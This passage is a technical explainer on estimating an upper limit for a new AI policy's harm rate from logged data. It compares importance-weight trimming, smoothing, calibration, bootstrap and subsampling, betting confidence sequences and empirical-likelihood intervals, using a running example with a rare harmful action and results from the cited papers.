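A numerator that varies within a group can have a larger effect on the estimate. *On Flexible Inverse Probability of Treatment and Intensity Weighting* (Tompkins, Dubin and Wallace, 2024) studies weights that also correct for how often a clinic sees each patient, since sicker patients tend to come more often. The numerator of the visit weights can be any positive function of the variables in the outcome model. Analysts usually choose the visit rate predicted from those variables alone, which typically lowers the variance.

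An operator with an AI log can't freely choose the numerator of the importance weight, because it defines the policy under evaluation. If the operator followed the medical method and used each action's overall frequency under the old policy as the numerator, every weight in the running example would be 1, and the estimate would centre on the old policy's harm rate of 0.102%.

Self-normalising, the step from IPS to SNIPS, corrects only the total weight. It divides all the weights by the same number, so a B record still counts 526 times as much as any other record, and the standard error hardly changes.

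Trimming, smoothing and calibration change the largest weights relative to the rest. This can reduce the influence of a single B record, but it can also change the quantity being estimated.

### What a trimmed estimate measures

Trimming at a threshold $c$ replaces $w$ by $\min(w, c)$, which equals $w$ times $\min(1, c/w)$. The factor $w$ turns an average over old traffic into one over new traffic, as before, so

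$$E_{old}[\min(w,c)\,H] = E_{new}\left[H \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{c}{w}\right)\right].$$

Trimming caps each weight $w$ at $c$, so a harm under the new policy counts in full if $w \le c$ and as a fraction $c/w$ otherwise. With $c = 20$, harm from action B, whose weight is 500, counts at 20/500, or 4%. The trimmed estimate centres on 0.04 × 1% + 0.095% = 0.135%, although the true harm rate is 1.095%.

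The table shows other thresholds for a log of 10,000 records. The typical error is the root mean squared error, which combines the bias and the standard error. The last column, explained below, shows how much of the new policy's traffic the trimmed weights leave out.

| Threshold | Estimate centres on | Standard error (points) | Typical error (points) | Missing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.135% | 0.09 | 0.96 | 4.8% |
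| 100 | 0.295% | 0.45 | 0.92 | 4.0% |
| 250 | 0.595% | 1.12 | 1.23 | 2.5% |
| None | 1.095% | 2.24 | 2.24 | 0% |

Trimming the weights at 20 or 100 more than halves the typical error (fourth column), and the best threshold, about 83, reduces it to 0.91 points. Tompkins and colleagues recommend trimming when the extreme weights arise because patients' characteristics strongly determine their treatment. But at the best threshold the estimate centres on 0.26%, so an operator who ships when the estimate is below 0.5% would usually approve the policy.

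Bootstrapping the trimmed estimate does not reveal the problem. With $c = 20$, a log with one harmful B record gives an estimate of about 0.3% and a normal 95% interval from −0.1% to 0.7%. The interval contains the true rate in fewer than 1% of logs, down from 18% without trimming. With a million records, it contains the trimmed estimate's expected value, 0.135%, almost 95% of the time, but almost never contains the true rate, 1.095%. Random record weights give the same result because the estimates they produce also centre on the trimmed estimate.

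### When trimming does no damage

Discarding patients with extreme weights did not hurt the estimate in Austin's simulations because the treatment helped everyone equally. Chaudhuri and Hill (2024) point out in *Heavy Tail Robust Estimation and Inference for Average Treatment Effects* that when the effect varies between patients, removing some of them may give the effect for a different population.

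A harm rate is a level, not a difference, so the condition is that harm is unrelated to the weight. If every action in the running example, including B, caused harm 1.095% of the time, a self-normalised trimmed estimate would centre on the true rate at any threshold. Without self-normalising, the estimate would centre slightly low, at 1.04% for $c = 20$, because the trimmed weights average 0.952 instead of 1.

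Harmful actions are likely to have large weights. A weight is large when the old policy rarely took an action that the new one takes, and developers may have trained the old policy to avoid that action because it was dangerous. The action may also have been rare for an unrelated reason, such as cost or tone. With only one or two examples in the log, the operator can hardly tell which reason applies.

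Trimming can only lower the expected estimate, because harm labels are never negative. This is dangerous for an upper limit on harm because it can make the limit too low.

### Adding the missing weight to the upper limit

Bottou and colleagues accept the bias and put a bound on it. The part of each weight that trimming removes, $w - \min(w,c)$, is never negative, and $H$ lies between 0 and 1. Since the full weights average 1,

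$$0 \;\le\; V - E_{old}[\min(w,c)\,H] \;\le\; 1 - E_{old}[\min(w,c)].$$

The right-hand side is the missing weight, which in the running example with $c = 20$ is 1 − (0.0001 × 20 + 0.95) = 4.8%. Ignoring sampling error, the harm rate therefore lies between 0.135% and 4.9%, a range that includes the true value.

Bottou and colleagues set weights above the threshold to zero instead of capping them at the threshold, which gives a slightly wider range here, from 0.095% to 5.1%. The bound also holds when the old policy never takes some action, because it counts the new policy's whole probability of taking that action as missing.

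The upper end of the range equals 1 minus the trimmed estimate of the *harmless* rate. Without trimming, the upper limit based on that rate falls below the true harm rate in logs with three or more harmless B records, because each one adds 5 points to the estimated harmless rate and can push it above 100%. With $c = 20$, three such records lower the upper end only from 5.1% to 4.5%. Bootstrapping this upper end therefore gives a limit that practically always covers the true rate but is still too high to permit a release.

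An operator who can query both policies doesn't need the log to find the missing weight. For a request $x$, the average trimmed weight is

$$\sum_a \min\left(\pi_{new}(a \mid x),\; c\,\pi_{old}(a \mid x)\right),$$

which is easy to compute when there are few possible actions. It requires no harm labels, so it can show before any labelling starts how wide the range will be.

Bottou and colleagues use an "outer" interval for the uncertainty due to the limited number of records and an "inner" interval for the uncertainty due to the missing weight. Collecting more logs of the same kind narrows the outer interval, and changing how the old policy explores can narrow the inner one. With $c = 20$, the outer interval in the running example extends about 0.2 points on either side, while the inner one is 4.8 points wide. A longer log would therefore help only if the operator also raised the trimming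 threshold. With a million records, the operator could stop trimming, because the standard error of IPS would be about 0.22 points.

Self-normalising divides the trimmed weights by their average, 0.952, which raises the estimate from 0.135% to 0.142%. The weights then average 1 again, which hides the shortfall left by trimming. Bottou and colleagues warn that self-normalising gives wrong results when the log covers parts of the problem poorly.

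Outside knowledge can narrow the range. If the operator were sure that the heavily weighted actions cause harm at most 30% of the time, they would need to add only 30% of the missing weight, and the upper end would fall to about 1.6%. To bring the upper end below 0.5%, the operator would have to know that these actions cause harm less than about 7.6% of the time, which is false for action B.

Weights can sometimes be made smaller without introducing bias. In their Bing study, Bottou and colleagues first weighted each page by the probability of the random reserve the system had drawn. But clicks depend on the advertisements displayed, and many reserves produce the same display. Weighting by the probability of the display instead made the inner intervals much narrower. This works only if the policy change affects the outcome entirely through the variable used for weighting. Weighting by the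 display alone would not work for revenue, because the change also affects the price of a click. An AI operator could similarly weight by the final response when several internal choices lead to the same one, if the probability of that response is known.

### Choosing the threshold from the data

Bottou and colleagues set the threshold at the fifth-largest weight in the log and report very consistent results, though they admit in a footnote that the theory requires choosing the threshold before seeing the data. The rule also depends on weights that vary smoothly. In the running example, more than 99% of logs contain fewer than five B records, so the fifth-largest weight is 0.95, the weight of every ordinary record. Because the rule keeps only weights strictly below the threshold, it would discard every record in these logs and leave a range from 0% to 100%.

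Trying several thresholds and reporting the most favourable limit is more dangerous. About 45% of logs contain at least one harmless B record but no harmful one. In these logs, raising the threshold from 20 to 500 lowers the upper end of the range from about 5% to 0.1% or less, before sampling error. The operator can avoid this by choosing the threshold from the two policies' probabilities before looking at the harm labels.

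A common alternative is to choose the threshold that minimises the mean squared error. Ma and Wang (2019), in *Robust Inference Using Inverse Probability Weighting*, work out what this does to the interval when the untrimmed estimate has infinite variance. They drop every case whose propensity $e$ is below a threshold $b$. The bias is then approximately minus the average outcome at very low propensities times the share of cases dropped. For a harm label with probability $h$ at those propensities, their formula for the best threshold becomes

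$$b \cdot \Pr(e \le b) = \frac{1}{2nh}.$$

In the earlier heavy-tailed example, the share of cases with propensities below $t$ is $\sqrt t$. With 10,000 cases and a 20% chance of harm throughout, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.4%, which drops 6.3% of cases. The bias is about −1.3 percentage points and the standard error is 1.7 points. Even if the errors were normal, a one-sided 95% upper limit that ignored this bias would cover the true harm rate only about 82% of the time.

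Ma and Wang show that if the trimming threshold shrinks quickly as the data grow, the estimate's errors have the same stable distribution as without trimming. A threshold that shrinks slowly makes the errors normal, but the bias is then large compared with the standard error. The threshold with the lowest mean squared error lies between these cases. There, the distribution of the errors is neither normal nor stable, and the bias doesn't become negligible.

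### Smooth trimming and the bootstrap

Another approach is to change the quantity being estimated. *Asymptotic causal inference with observational studies trimmed by the estimated propensity scores* (Yang and Ding, 2017) estimates the average treatment effect only for people with propensities in a chosen range, such as 10% to 90%. When the propensities are estimated, a small change in the fitted model can move people into or out of this group. Earlier methods treated the group as fixed and ignored that uncertainty.

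Yang and Ding replace the sharp cut-offs $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ by a weight that rises and falls smoothly:

$$\omega_\varepsilon(e) = \Phi_\varepsilon(e - \alpha_1)\,\Phi_\varepsilon(\alpha_2 - e),$$

where $\Phi_\varepsilon$ is the cumulative normal distribution with standard deviation $\varepsilon$. The estimate then behaves in large samples like an average of independent contributions, so an ordinary bootstrap that refits the propensity model is valid. A smaller $\varepsilon$ brings the result closer to the sharply defined group but can increase the variance, and they suggest trying several values. They also prove that the bootstrap works with sharp cut-offs, provided that no positive share of people lies exactly on one.

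In simulations with 500 people, the bootstrap variances were usually within about 10% of the true ones for both sharp and smooth trimming, even when the estimate was badly wrong. In one scenario, the true effect in the target group was 5.96, but the sharply trimmed estimates averaged 8.93. Misspecified models caused this error, rather than the trimming. The bootstrap still put the variance of the estimates at 1.38, close to the true value of 1.42.

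When the probabilities are recorded, the operator has little need for smooth weights. Capping a weight at $c$ is already continuous, so a record whose weight is just above $c$ changes very little. The larger problem is that trimming restricts the estimate to the requests it keeps. In the running example, the old policy takes action B with probability 0.0001 on every request, so a rule that keeps only requests where this probability is between 10% and 90% would leave none to evaluate.

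### Estimating the bias and adding it back

Ma and Wang keep the original target and estimate what trimming removed. Among treated cases with low propensities, they regress the outcome on the propensity, using a straight line or a quadratic curve. They use the fit to predict the outcomes of the dropped cases and add these predictions to the estimate.

The paper's confidence interval comes from subsampling, which means repeatedly drawing $m$ records without replacement, with $m$ much smaller than $n$, and recomputing the corrected estimate divided by its own standard error. The paper's simulations use $m = n/\log n$, or about 1,086 for a log of 10,000 records. Subsampling adapts to both normal and non-normal errors.

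The proof requires that the share of very small propensities follows an approximate power law near zero and that the average outcome varies smoothly with the propensity there. The threshold must also shrink as the data grow rather than stay fixed. Ma and Wang warn that the correction can be unreliable if many propensities form a spike close to zero, because the regression must then extrapolate. The running example is an extreme case, since every B record has a propensity of 0.0001 and there are usually no more than one or two such records.

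One example of the method uses data from a 1970s job-training programme, comparing 185 participants with 1,157 people from a general survey. A randomised experiment had put the effect on yearly earnings at \$1,794. Without trimming, the weighted estimate was \$1,451, with a robust 95% interval from −\$1,763 to \$2,739. Trimming at the threshold with the lowest estimated mean squared error removed only five people. The corrected estimates stayed close to the experimental result over a range of thresholds, while the conventional intervals were narrower and shifted with the threshold. This is encouraging, but a single data set can't establish coverage.

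Chaudhuri and Hill trim on the weighted outcome $Z$ instead of the propensity, because a tiny propensity can't make $Z$ large when the outcome is zero. They remove the few values of $Z$ farthest from the average, fit a power law to a larger set of extreme values, and use it to estimate the bias from trimming. The resulting estimate has approximately normal errors in large samples if $Z$ has a continuous distribution. If the variance of $Z$ is infinite, its tails must also follow a power law.

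The simulations used samples of 100 to 1,000 people, with 10,000 data sets per design. Removing one or two values gave estimates with little bias and nearly normal errors, and the tests' actual error rates were close to their stated ones. Trimming on a patient characteristic required up to 145 times as many removals for comparable results (290 people out of 1,000 instead of two). In the main designs, $Z$ was symmetric around zero, so trimming caused no bias. In asymmetric designs, the correction still worked well overall, though the errors were somewhat further from normal in some cases.

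Weighted harms don't meet the continuity condition, because most are exactly zero and the ordinary harms in the running example are all 0.95. With 10,000 records, the rule would remove the two most extreme values. If the log has one harmful B record and ten ordinary harms, the ten tie for second place and the rule removes all eleven, leaving an estimate of zero. The power-law fit would then have only two distinct positive values.

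### Smoothing and calibrating the largest weights

Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2017), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, also use a power-law tail, but they apply it only to the weights. They designed the method for simulations in which an analyst draws from one distribution and reweights the draws to represent another. For $n$ draws, the method fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a flexible model of upper tails, to the largest $\min(n/5,\, 3\sqrt n)$ weights, which is 300 out of 10,000. It then replaces each of these weights with the value expected for its rank under the fitted distribution, capped at the largest original weight. The same fit also shows when the tail is too heavy for reliable estimates.

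*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* compares Pareto smoothing with a rule by Ionides that trims weights at $\sqrt n$ times the average weight, or roughly 100 in the running example. In a test where the weights had infinite variance, both rules gave much more stable estimates than raw weights. Pareto smoothing was less biased because it spreads the largest weights along a curve instead of setting them all to one value. But it needs a tail that a smooth curve can describe. A log with 299 weights of 0.95 and one of 500 has no such tail, and a log without B records has nothing to smooth.

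Isotonic calibration addresses errors in estimated propensities. In *Stabilized Inverse Probability Weighting via Isotonic Calibration*, van der Laan, Lin and colleagues (2024) start by predicting each person's propensity with a model that was not fitted to that person's data. They sort people from lowest to highest predicted propensity and divide them into blocks so that the observed share of treated people never falls from one block to the next. Each treated person's weight is the number of people in their block divided by the number treated in that block. A weight can then be very large only if treatment was rare among people with similar predictions. The theory assumes that the true propensities stay above some positive minimum.

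They tested the method on 250 simulated data sets of 4,302 people in each of several settings, using an augmented estimator. The table shows the coverage of 95% intervals in the four settings with limited overlap:

| Treatment of the estimated propensities | Setting 18 | Setting 20 | Setting 22 | Setting 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 56% | 18% | 53% |
| Trimmed to between 1% and 99% | 0% | 21% | 0% | 16% |
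| Trimmed at a threshold chosen from the data | 25% | 56% | 18% | 53% |
| Isotonic calibration | 95% | 92% | 79% | 92% |

Fixed trimming made coverage worse in every setting because it increased the bias. The data-driven threshold gave the same results as no trimming. Calibration did far better, mainly because it reduced the bias, although its standard errors were larger in two settings. Calibration did about as well as the other methods where overlap was good.

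An operator with accurate recorded probabilities has no such errors to correct, but calibration could still remove some chance variation. If a log in the running example contained two B records instead of the expected one, calibration would set B's logging probability to 2 in 10,000 and give each record a weight of 250. Together they would carry 5% of the total weight, which is B's correct share under the new policy. If a log contains no B records, calibration has none to reweight, and the estimated harm rate stays near 0.1%.

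## Intervals that stay valid when weights are large

When the log lacks the important records, an interval has to use information from outside the log. This information can be the largest weight the two policies allow, the fact that importance weights average exactly 1, or an assumption about how the weights behave beyond the largest one observed.

### Why the records alone are not enough

Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that no informative confidence interval for a mean is valid for all distributions. To see why, take any distribution of the weighted harm $wH$ and alter it so that one record in a million has an enormous value. A log of 10,000 records misses that value with probability $0.999999^{10{,}000}$, or 99%, so the altered traffic nearly always produces logs that look like the original ones. But the rare value can be large enough to raise the mean to any level $m$. A 95% upper limit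 that is valid for the altered traffic must be at least $m$ in 95% of its logs, and therefore in at least 94% of logs from the original traffic. This holds for every $m$, so the limit must be infinite in at least 94% of the original traffic's logs, even if that traffic has no large values.

A harm rate can't exceed 100%, but a harmful action missing from the log can still add a lot to it. Suppose such an action occurs once in a million records and has a weight of 500,000. It adds 50 percentage points to the new policy's harm rate, yet 99% of logs with 10,000 records don't contain it. An operator can't rule this out from the products $wH$ alone, but usually can by also checking the weights. Weights average 1 over all traffic, so if this action existed, the other weights would average only about 0.5, and the operator would usually see that low average in the log.

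Medical studies with few patients per group have the same difficulty. *Stable Probability Weighting* (Karapakula, 2023) quotes Rothe, who assumed normally distributed outcomes in a 2017 paper. Rothe called the assumption restrictive but thought valid inference in small groups was impossible without some added structure. Harm labels are not normally distributed, but they lie between 0 and 1, and that bound could provide the structure.

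### Drawing fewer records than the log holds

The *m*-out-of-*n* bootstrap and subsampling are the standard repairs for heavy-tailed weights. The bootstrap version draws with replacement and subsampling draws without, but otherwise the steps are the same:

1. Choose a number $m$ much smaller than $n$.
2. Draw $m$ records and recompute the estimate, $\hat V^*_m$.
3. Repeat many times, and find the 5th percentile $q_{0.05}$ of the deviations $\hat V^*_m - \hat V$.
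4. Shrink this percentile, because small samples have larger errors than the full log. With tail index $\gamma$ between 1 and 2, the one-sided 95% upper limit is

$$\hat V - \left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^{1 - 1/\gamma} q_{0.05}.$$

The exponent is 1/2 when the variance is finite and 1/3 when $\gamma = 1.5$. With 1,086 draws from 10,000 records, the shrinking factor is therefore 0.48 for $\gamma = 1.5$, compared with 0.33 under finite variance.

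The smaller draw of 1,086 includes the largest record only about 10% of the time, compared with about 63% for an ordinary resample. This helps because the replicates then differ in which large records they contain, much as fresh small logs would.

The operator rarely knows $\gamma$, but dividing by standard errors in Ma and Wang's method cancels the unknown rate. Heiler and Kazak, in *Valid inference for treatment effect parameters under irregular identification* (2021), instead adapt the *m*-out-of-*n* bootstrap to work with or without extreme propensities, and choose $m$ by combining bootstrap results. They report that their method compares favourably with conventional ones in simulations. Both methods' guarantees hold only for large samples. Like Ma and Wang, Heiler and Kazak restrict the extremes. Karapakula notes that they limit how often extreme weighted outcomes occur.

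Neither method can correct for harmful records that are missing from the log. A resampled IPS estimate is never negative, so no deviation is below $-\hat V$, and the formula in step 4 can't give a limit above $2\hat V$. In a log of the running example with ten ordinary harms and no harmful B record, that maximum is 0.19%, whatever $m$ and $\gamma$ the operator chooses. The true rate is 1.095%, so the limit is too low in the same 82% of logs as before. The version with standard errors fails here because about a third of the subsamples contain no harm and have a standard error of zero.

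### A known maximum weight

Suppose the operator knows that no weight exceeds 500. If harmful B records occur with probability $p$, a log of $n$ records contains none with probability $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so a log without a harmful B record gives a 95% upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on their frequency. Each carries a weight of 500, so the limit on B's contribution to the harm rate is

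$$\frac{3 \times 500}{10{,}000} = 15\%.$$

The true contribution is 1 percentage point. The limit is valid at this sample size and does not rely on large-sample theory, but it is 30 times the operator's threshold of 0.5%.

*Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits* (Karampatziakis, Langford and Mineiro, 2019) uses a version of this bound for the whole harm rate as a baseline. The analyst divides each $wH$ by the maximum weight to get a number between 0 and 1, then replaces it with a random draw that is 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise. The analyst computes an exact binomial interval from the draws and multiplies it by the maximum weight. In the running example, an ordinary harm becomes a 1 with a probability of only 0.2%. A log with no harmful B record therefore nearly always yields no 1s and an upper limit of 15%, and a log with one such record yields a limit of about 24%. Both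 limits are above the true rate, so coverage is practically 100%.

An empirical Bernstein bound also uses the sample variance $\hat\sigma^2$ of the weighted harms. In the form that Bourigault and Bourigault (2026), in *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, use for a single policy and threshold, the upper limit is

$$\hat V + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2 \ell}{n}} + \frac{7W\ell}{3(n-1)}, \qquad \ell = \log\frac{2}{\delta},$$

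where $W$ is the maximum weight and $\delta$ the permitted error rate. The last term protects against values that the log doesn't contain. In the log without a harmful B record, the first two terms add up to less than 0.2 percentage points and the last is 43 points. This bound becomes useful only with much longer logs, where the last term shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

Any bound that scales with the largest possible weight is looser than necessary when large weights are rare. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a trial that assigns a new treatment with probability 1/5 to most patients but only 1/1,000 to a small high-risk group. Nearly all the weights for that treatment are 5, but the bound must be calculated with 1,000.

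Some weights have no maximum, for instance when both policies draw from continuous distributions. A known moment can then take its place. Deligiannidis, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On importance sampling and independent Metropolis–Hastings with an unbounded weight function*, assume that $E[w^p]$ is finite for some $p$. For $p \ge 2$, they bound the probability that the average weight $\bar w$ is far above 1:

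$$\Pr(\bar w \ge 1 + t) \le \left(\frac{2p\,E[w^p]^{1/p}}{t\sqrt n}\right)^p.$$

To compute a limit, the analyst needs to know the size of the moment, because knowing that it is finite gives only a rate of convergence. In the running example, $E[w^2]$ is 25.9, so a one-sided Chebyshev inequality adds $\sqrt{19 \times 25.9/10{,}000}$, or 22 percentage points, to the IPS estimate. This limit is also valid, but looser than the 15% from the maximum weight.

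### Betting on the harmless rate

The known mean weight gives a better limit in this log. Since $E[w] = 1$,

$$E_{old}[w(1-H)] = 1 - V,$$

so a *lower* limit on the weighted harmless rate, subtracted from 1, is an upper limit on harm. Waudby-Smith and colleagues call this the mirroring trick. As with the bootstrap of the harmless rate, missing records then tend to make the limit on harm too high, which is the safe direction.

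Betting intervals turn this into a guarantee for every sample size. To test a candidate harm rate $v$, the analyst runs an imaginary gamble against it:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. For each record in turn, multiply the wealth by $1 + \lambda_i\left[w_i(1-H_i) - (1-v)\right]$. The bet $\lambda_i$ lies between 0 and $1/(1-v)$ and may depend only on earlier records.
3. Reject $v$ if the wealth ever reaches 20.
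4. Take the largest $v$ that survives as the 95% upper limit.

If $v$ is the true harm rate, each factor averages 1, so the gamble is fair. The restriction on $\lambda_i$ keeps the wealth from going negative. Then, by Ville's inequality, the wealth reaches 20 with probability at most 1 in 20. The proof works without a maximum weight because a large weight can only be a gain for the gambler. The operator can also check the limit after every record and stop at any time, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval.

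In the running example, we use a fixed bet of $\lambda = 0.5$. In a log with ten ordinary harms and no B record, each harm cuts the wealth by almost half, while each of the other 9,990 records multiplies it by slightly more than 1 if $v$ is above 5%. The wealth reaches 20 for harm rates above about 5.2%, so the upper limit is about 5.2%. Adding one harmful or one harmless B record moves the limit by about 0.1 percentage points or less. Like the 5.1% from bootstrapping the harmless rate, this limit practically always covers the true rate but is too high to permit a release.

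The bet sizes affect the width of the interval but not its validity. Waudby-Smith and colleagues suggest bets that shrink as the log grows and as the observed variance rises. The analyst can also use a model to predict each outcome, which can narrow the interval if the predictions are good. Their method caps the predictions for heavily weighted records so that the largest possible loss stays known. A looser cap gives narrower intervals for long logs but wider ones for short logs. The method remains valid even if the old policy changes while it collects the data.

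Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, add a second bet, on the weights themselves. Applied to an upper limit on harm, each factor becomes

$$1 + \lambda_1 (w - 1) + \lambda_2\left[w(1-H) - (1-v)\right].$$

Setting $\lambda_1 = 0$ gives the gamble above. Setting $\lambda_1 = -\lambda_2$ cancels the weights and leaves $1 + \lambda_2(v - wH)$, a direct bet that harm is rarer than $v$. A harmful record with a large weight now reduces the wealth, so $\lambda_2$ can be at most about $1/500$ in the running example, and the operator again needs to know the maximum weight. In a log without a harmful B record, the wealth grows to roughly $(1 + v/500)^{10{,}000}$, which reaches 20 at $v = 15\%$, the same limit as from counting absent records.

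In 1,000 simulated sequences of 100,000 records, each from a different distribution, with weights of 0, 0.5, 2 or 100, the intervals that used both bets covered the true value slightly more than 95% of the time, and their coverage approached 95% as the sequences grew. Intervals that left out the bet on the weights covered it too often, so they were wider than necessary. In a separate test on images of digits, with weights of at most 100, the method needed 657 logged records to establish that a new policy was better. A live comparison that served both policies needed 440.

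### Empirical likelihood

Karampatziakis and colleagues (2019) use the same information differently. They consider every joint distribution of weights and labels in which the weights stay within their known range and have a mean of 1. For each candidate harm rate $v$, they find the distribution with that harm rate that makes the logged data most probable. The 95% interval contains every $v$ for which the log-likelihood of that distribution is within 1.92 of the highest attainable. The analyst computes the lower limit directly and gets the upper limit by swapping the harmful and harmless labels.

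The distributions may include one weight that the log does not contain. In the running example, a log without B records has only weights of 0.95, so no reweighting of these records can produce a mean of 1. Some probability must therefore go to a larger weight. If that weight is 500, its probability is 0.0001, which is the frequency of action B. The log contains no information about whether such a record would be harmful, so the interval must allow for both possibilities. It runs from about 0.05% to 5.2% and contains the true rate.

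Unlike the betting interval with a fixed bet, this one changes substantially after only a few B records. One harmless B record lowers the upper limit to about 4.4%, and three lower it to about 2.5%. The limit still covers the true harm rate in practically every log of 10,000 records, although the theory behind the 1.92 holds only for large samples.

Karampatziakis and colleagues measured coverage on 40 classification datasets, which they converted into logged decisions with known true values. They computed 60 intervals for each dataset at a stated level of 95%:

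| Interval | Coverage | Median width relative to empirical likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical likelihood | 97.5% | 1 |
| Binomial with maximum weight | 99.6% | 2.89 |
| Normal approximation | 91.2% | 0.99 |

The normal interval is typically about as wide as the empirical-likelihood interval, but it is more often too narrow or in the wrong place. *Bayesian Inference of Contextual Bandit Policies via Empirical Likelihood* (2026) develops a Bayesian version of the empirical-likelihood method that also uses only the weights and outcomes from the log.

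For the log with ten ordinary harms and no B record, the methods give these 95% upper limits. The empirical-likelihood limit is the upper end of a two-sided interval, and the others are one-sided.

| Method | Outside information | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bootstrap | None | 0.15% |
| *m*-out-of-*n* bootstrap | Tail shape | At most 0.19% |
| Betting on the harmless rate | Mean weight of 1 | 5.2% |
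| Empirical likelihood | Mean weight of 1, range of weights | 5.2% |
| Binomial | Maximum weight | 15% |
| Chebyshev | Second moment of the weights | 22% |
| Empirical Bernstein | Maximum weight | 43% |
| *True harm rate* | | *1.095%* |

### The price of looking only at harmless records

The ranking in the table reverses for longer logs. Suppose action B were harmless, so that the new policy's harm rate was 0.095% and the operator should approve it. Using the maximum weight, the upper limit on B's contribution falls below the remaining 0.4 percentage points after about 370,000 records, ignoring the uncertainty about ordinary harms. Using a lower limit on the weighted harmless rate would require about four million records, even by the normal approximation. The harmless B records now have the huge weights, and the number of these records varies randomly, which makes the estimated harmless rate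 very noisy.

Bourigault and Bourigault study this effect in general. In their setting, an operator has several candidate policies, such as rules for choosing which language model answers a request, and wants to certify that one of them exceeds a cost budget on at most a share $u$ of requests. If the label $H$ marks requests over budget, this is the same as putting an upper limit on a harm rate. The operator may use the same log to choose the policy and to certify it. The operator knows the logging policy's probabilities, each candidate's probabilities and the maximum weight $W$, and the procedure may return "inconclusive".

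They compare two kinds of record. A full log keeps the action, the weight and the outcome. A reduced log keeps only the products $w(1-H)$ for each candidate, which are zero for every request over budget, whichever action caused it. Their theorem concerns a family of problems in which the old policy takes each candidate's action with probability $1/W$, and exactly one of $K$ candidates is safe, with an exceedance rate $\gamma$ below the permitted $u$. At a fixed chance of certifying the safe policy, the number of records needed is of the order

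$$\frac{W u \log(K/\delta)}{\gamma^2} \;\text{ for full logs,} \qquad \frac{W (1-u) \log(K/\delta)}{\gamma^2} \;\text{ for reduced logs.}$$

The ratio is $(1-u)/u$, which is 99 for a permitted rate of 1% and 199 for the operator's 0.5%. No method that uses only the reduced log can avoid the penalty, because a full log records which action led to each of the few failures, while in a reduced log the difference between actions appears only as a small change among a great many successes.

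The theorem also gives minimum sample sizes. For example, any method needs at least 59,000 full records or 24 million reduced ones when there are two candidates, the maximum weight is 500, the permitted rate is 0.5%, the safe policy's rate is 0.25%, the risk of false certification is 5% and the chance of certifying the safe policy is 90%. The 59,000 figure is far too low for planning. In the paper's simulations, the empirical Bernstein bound needed about five times $Wu\log(K/\delta)/\gamma^2$ records, which is about 7 million in this case.

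The repair requires no new outcomes. An operator who has stored the sums of $w(1-H)$ and $w^2(1-H)$ needs only two more numbers per candidate, the sums of $w$ and $w^2$. Subtracting the stored sums from these gives the sums of $wH$ and $w^2H$, from which the operator can compute the empirical Bernstein limit on harm. Methods that bet on both the weights and the outcomes also avoid the penalty.

The main experiment used RouterBench, a benchmark with the answers and costs of five language models on 36,481 prompts. Bourigault and Bourigault defined 32 candidate routers and simulated logs in which the old policy chose among the five models uniformly, so that no weight exceeded 5. The table shows the number of records that gave a 90% chance of certification:

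| Permitted share over budget | Empirical Bernstein on $wH$ | Betting on $wH$ | Empirical Bernstein on $w(1-H)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 800 | 7,300 |
| 5% | 1,900 | 1,500 | 26,700 |
| 1% | 8,600 | 6,900 | More than 300,000 |

With 3,640 records and a permitted share of 5%, the bound on $wH$ always certified a router, and the deployed routers had an average quality of 0.607. The bound on $w(1-H)$ almost always returned "inconclusive", so a reference router of quality 0.305 stayed in place. None of the valid procedures certified an unsafe router in the main experiment.

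A second experiment used 98,000 generations from seven open-weight model configurations on reasoning problems, and budgeted tokens instead of dollars. When up to 10% of requests were allowed to exceed the budget, betting on $wH$ needed 4,300 records and the bound on $w(1-H)$ needed 46,200. In a test with fresh generations, the method certified that the chosen router exceeded its budget on at most 9.7% of requests, and the observed share was 5.1% (102 of 2,000).

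Selecting a policy and certifying it on the same log also requires a correction. In a separate simulation, a naive rule that ignored the selection falsely certified a policy about 10% of the time instead of 5%. The valid bounds correct for selection through $\log K$, which grows slowly with the number of candidates $K$, so overlap matters far more. The theorem's required number of records grows in proportion to the maximum weight $W$. The routers in the main experiment had weights of at most 5, so a maximum weight of 500 would require 100 times as many records.

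### Diagnostics and the cases they miss

Before choosing an interval, an operator can check the log for signs of trouble, such as a small effective sample size or a single record that holds a large share of the total weight. The operator can also check the Pareto tail index $k$, which Vehtari and colleagues estimate from the largest weights as part of smoothing them. A larger $k$ means a heavier tail. The weights have finite variance if $k$ is below 0.5 and a finite mean if it is below 1. In their simulations, smoothed estimates were still useful for $k$ up to about 0.7, and they recommend a warning above that value.

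All three checks use only the weights, so Vehtari and colleagues also suggest estimating $k$ for the product of outcome and weight. If the outcome can be zero, they use $\sqrt{1+H^2}\,w$ instead. For a harm label, this multiplies the weights of harmful records by 1.41 and leaves the others unchanged, so the estimate of $k$ hardly depends on whether the harm falls on records with large or small weights. This matters a lot in the running example, where the same weights would give IPS a standard error of 0.03 percentage points if action B were never harmful and 5 points if it always were.

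A fourth check is to count the harmful records with high weights. This comes closest to what determines the quality of the estimate, but it also fails in some cases:

| Diagnostic | A case it misses |
|---|---|
| Largest share of the weight | With 250,000 records, no record holds more than about 0.2% of the weight, but the normal 95% interval covers the true harm rate only 87% of the time. |
| Effective sample size | The same log has an ESS of about 9,650, which suggests a standard error of 0.11 points. The true one is 0.45. |
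| Pareto tail index | If the log contains no B record, all weights are equal and there is no tail to fit. |
| Number of harmful high-weight records | Twenty such records look reassuring, but if they all come from one automated client they may amount to a single observation. |

A count of zero can also mean either that B is safe or that the log contains too few B records to tell, so the operator should count the harmless B records as well. If the new policy takes action B in 5% of requests, and B's contribution to the harm rate has to stay below 0.4 percentage points, B may cause harm at most 8% of the time. Establishing that with 95% confidence takes about 37 B records with no harm. The old policy produces that many in about 370,000 requests.

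## Which AI logs can be reweighted

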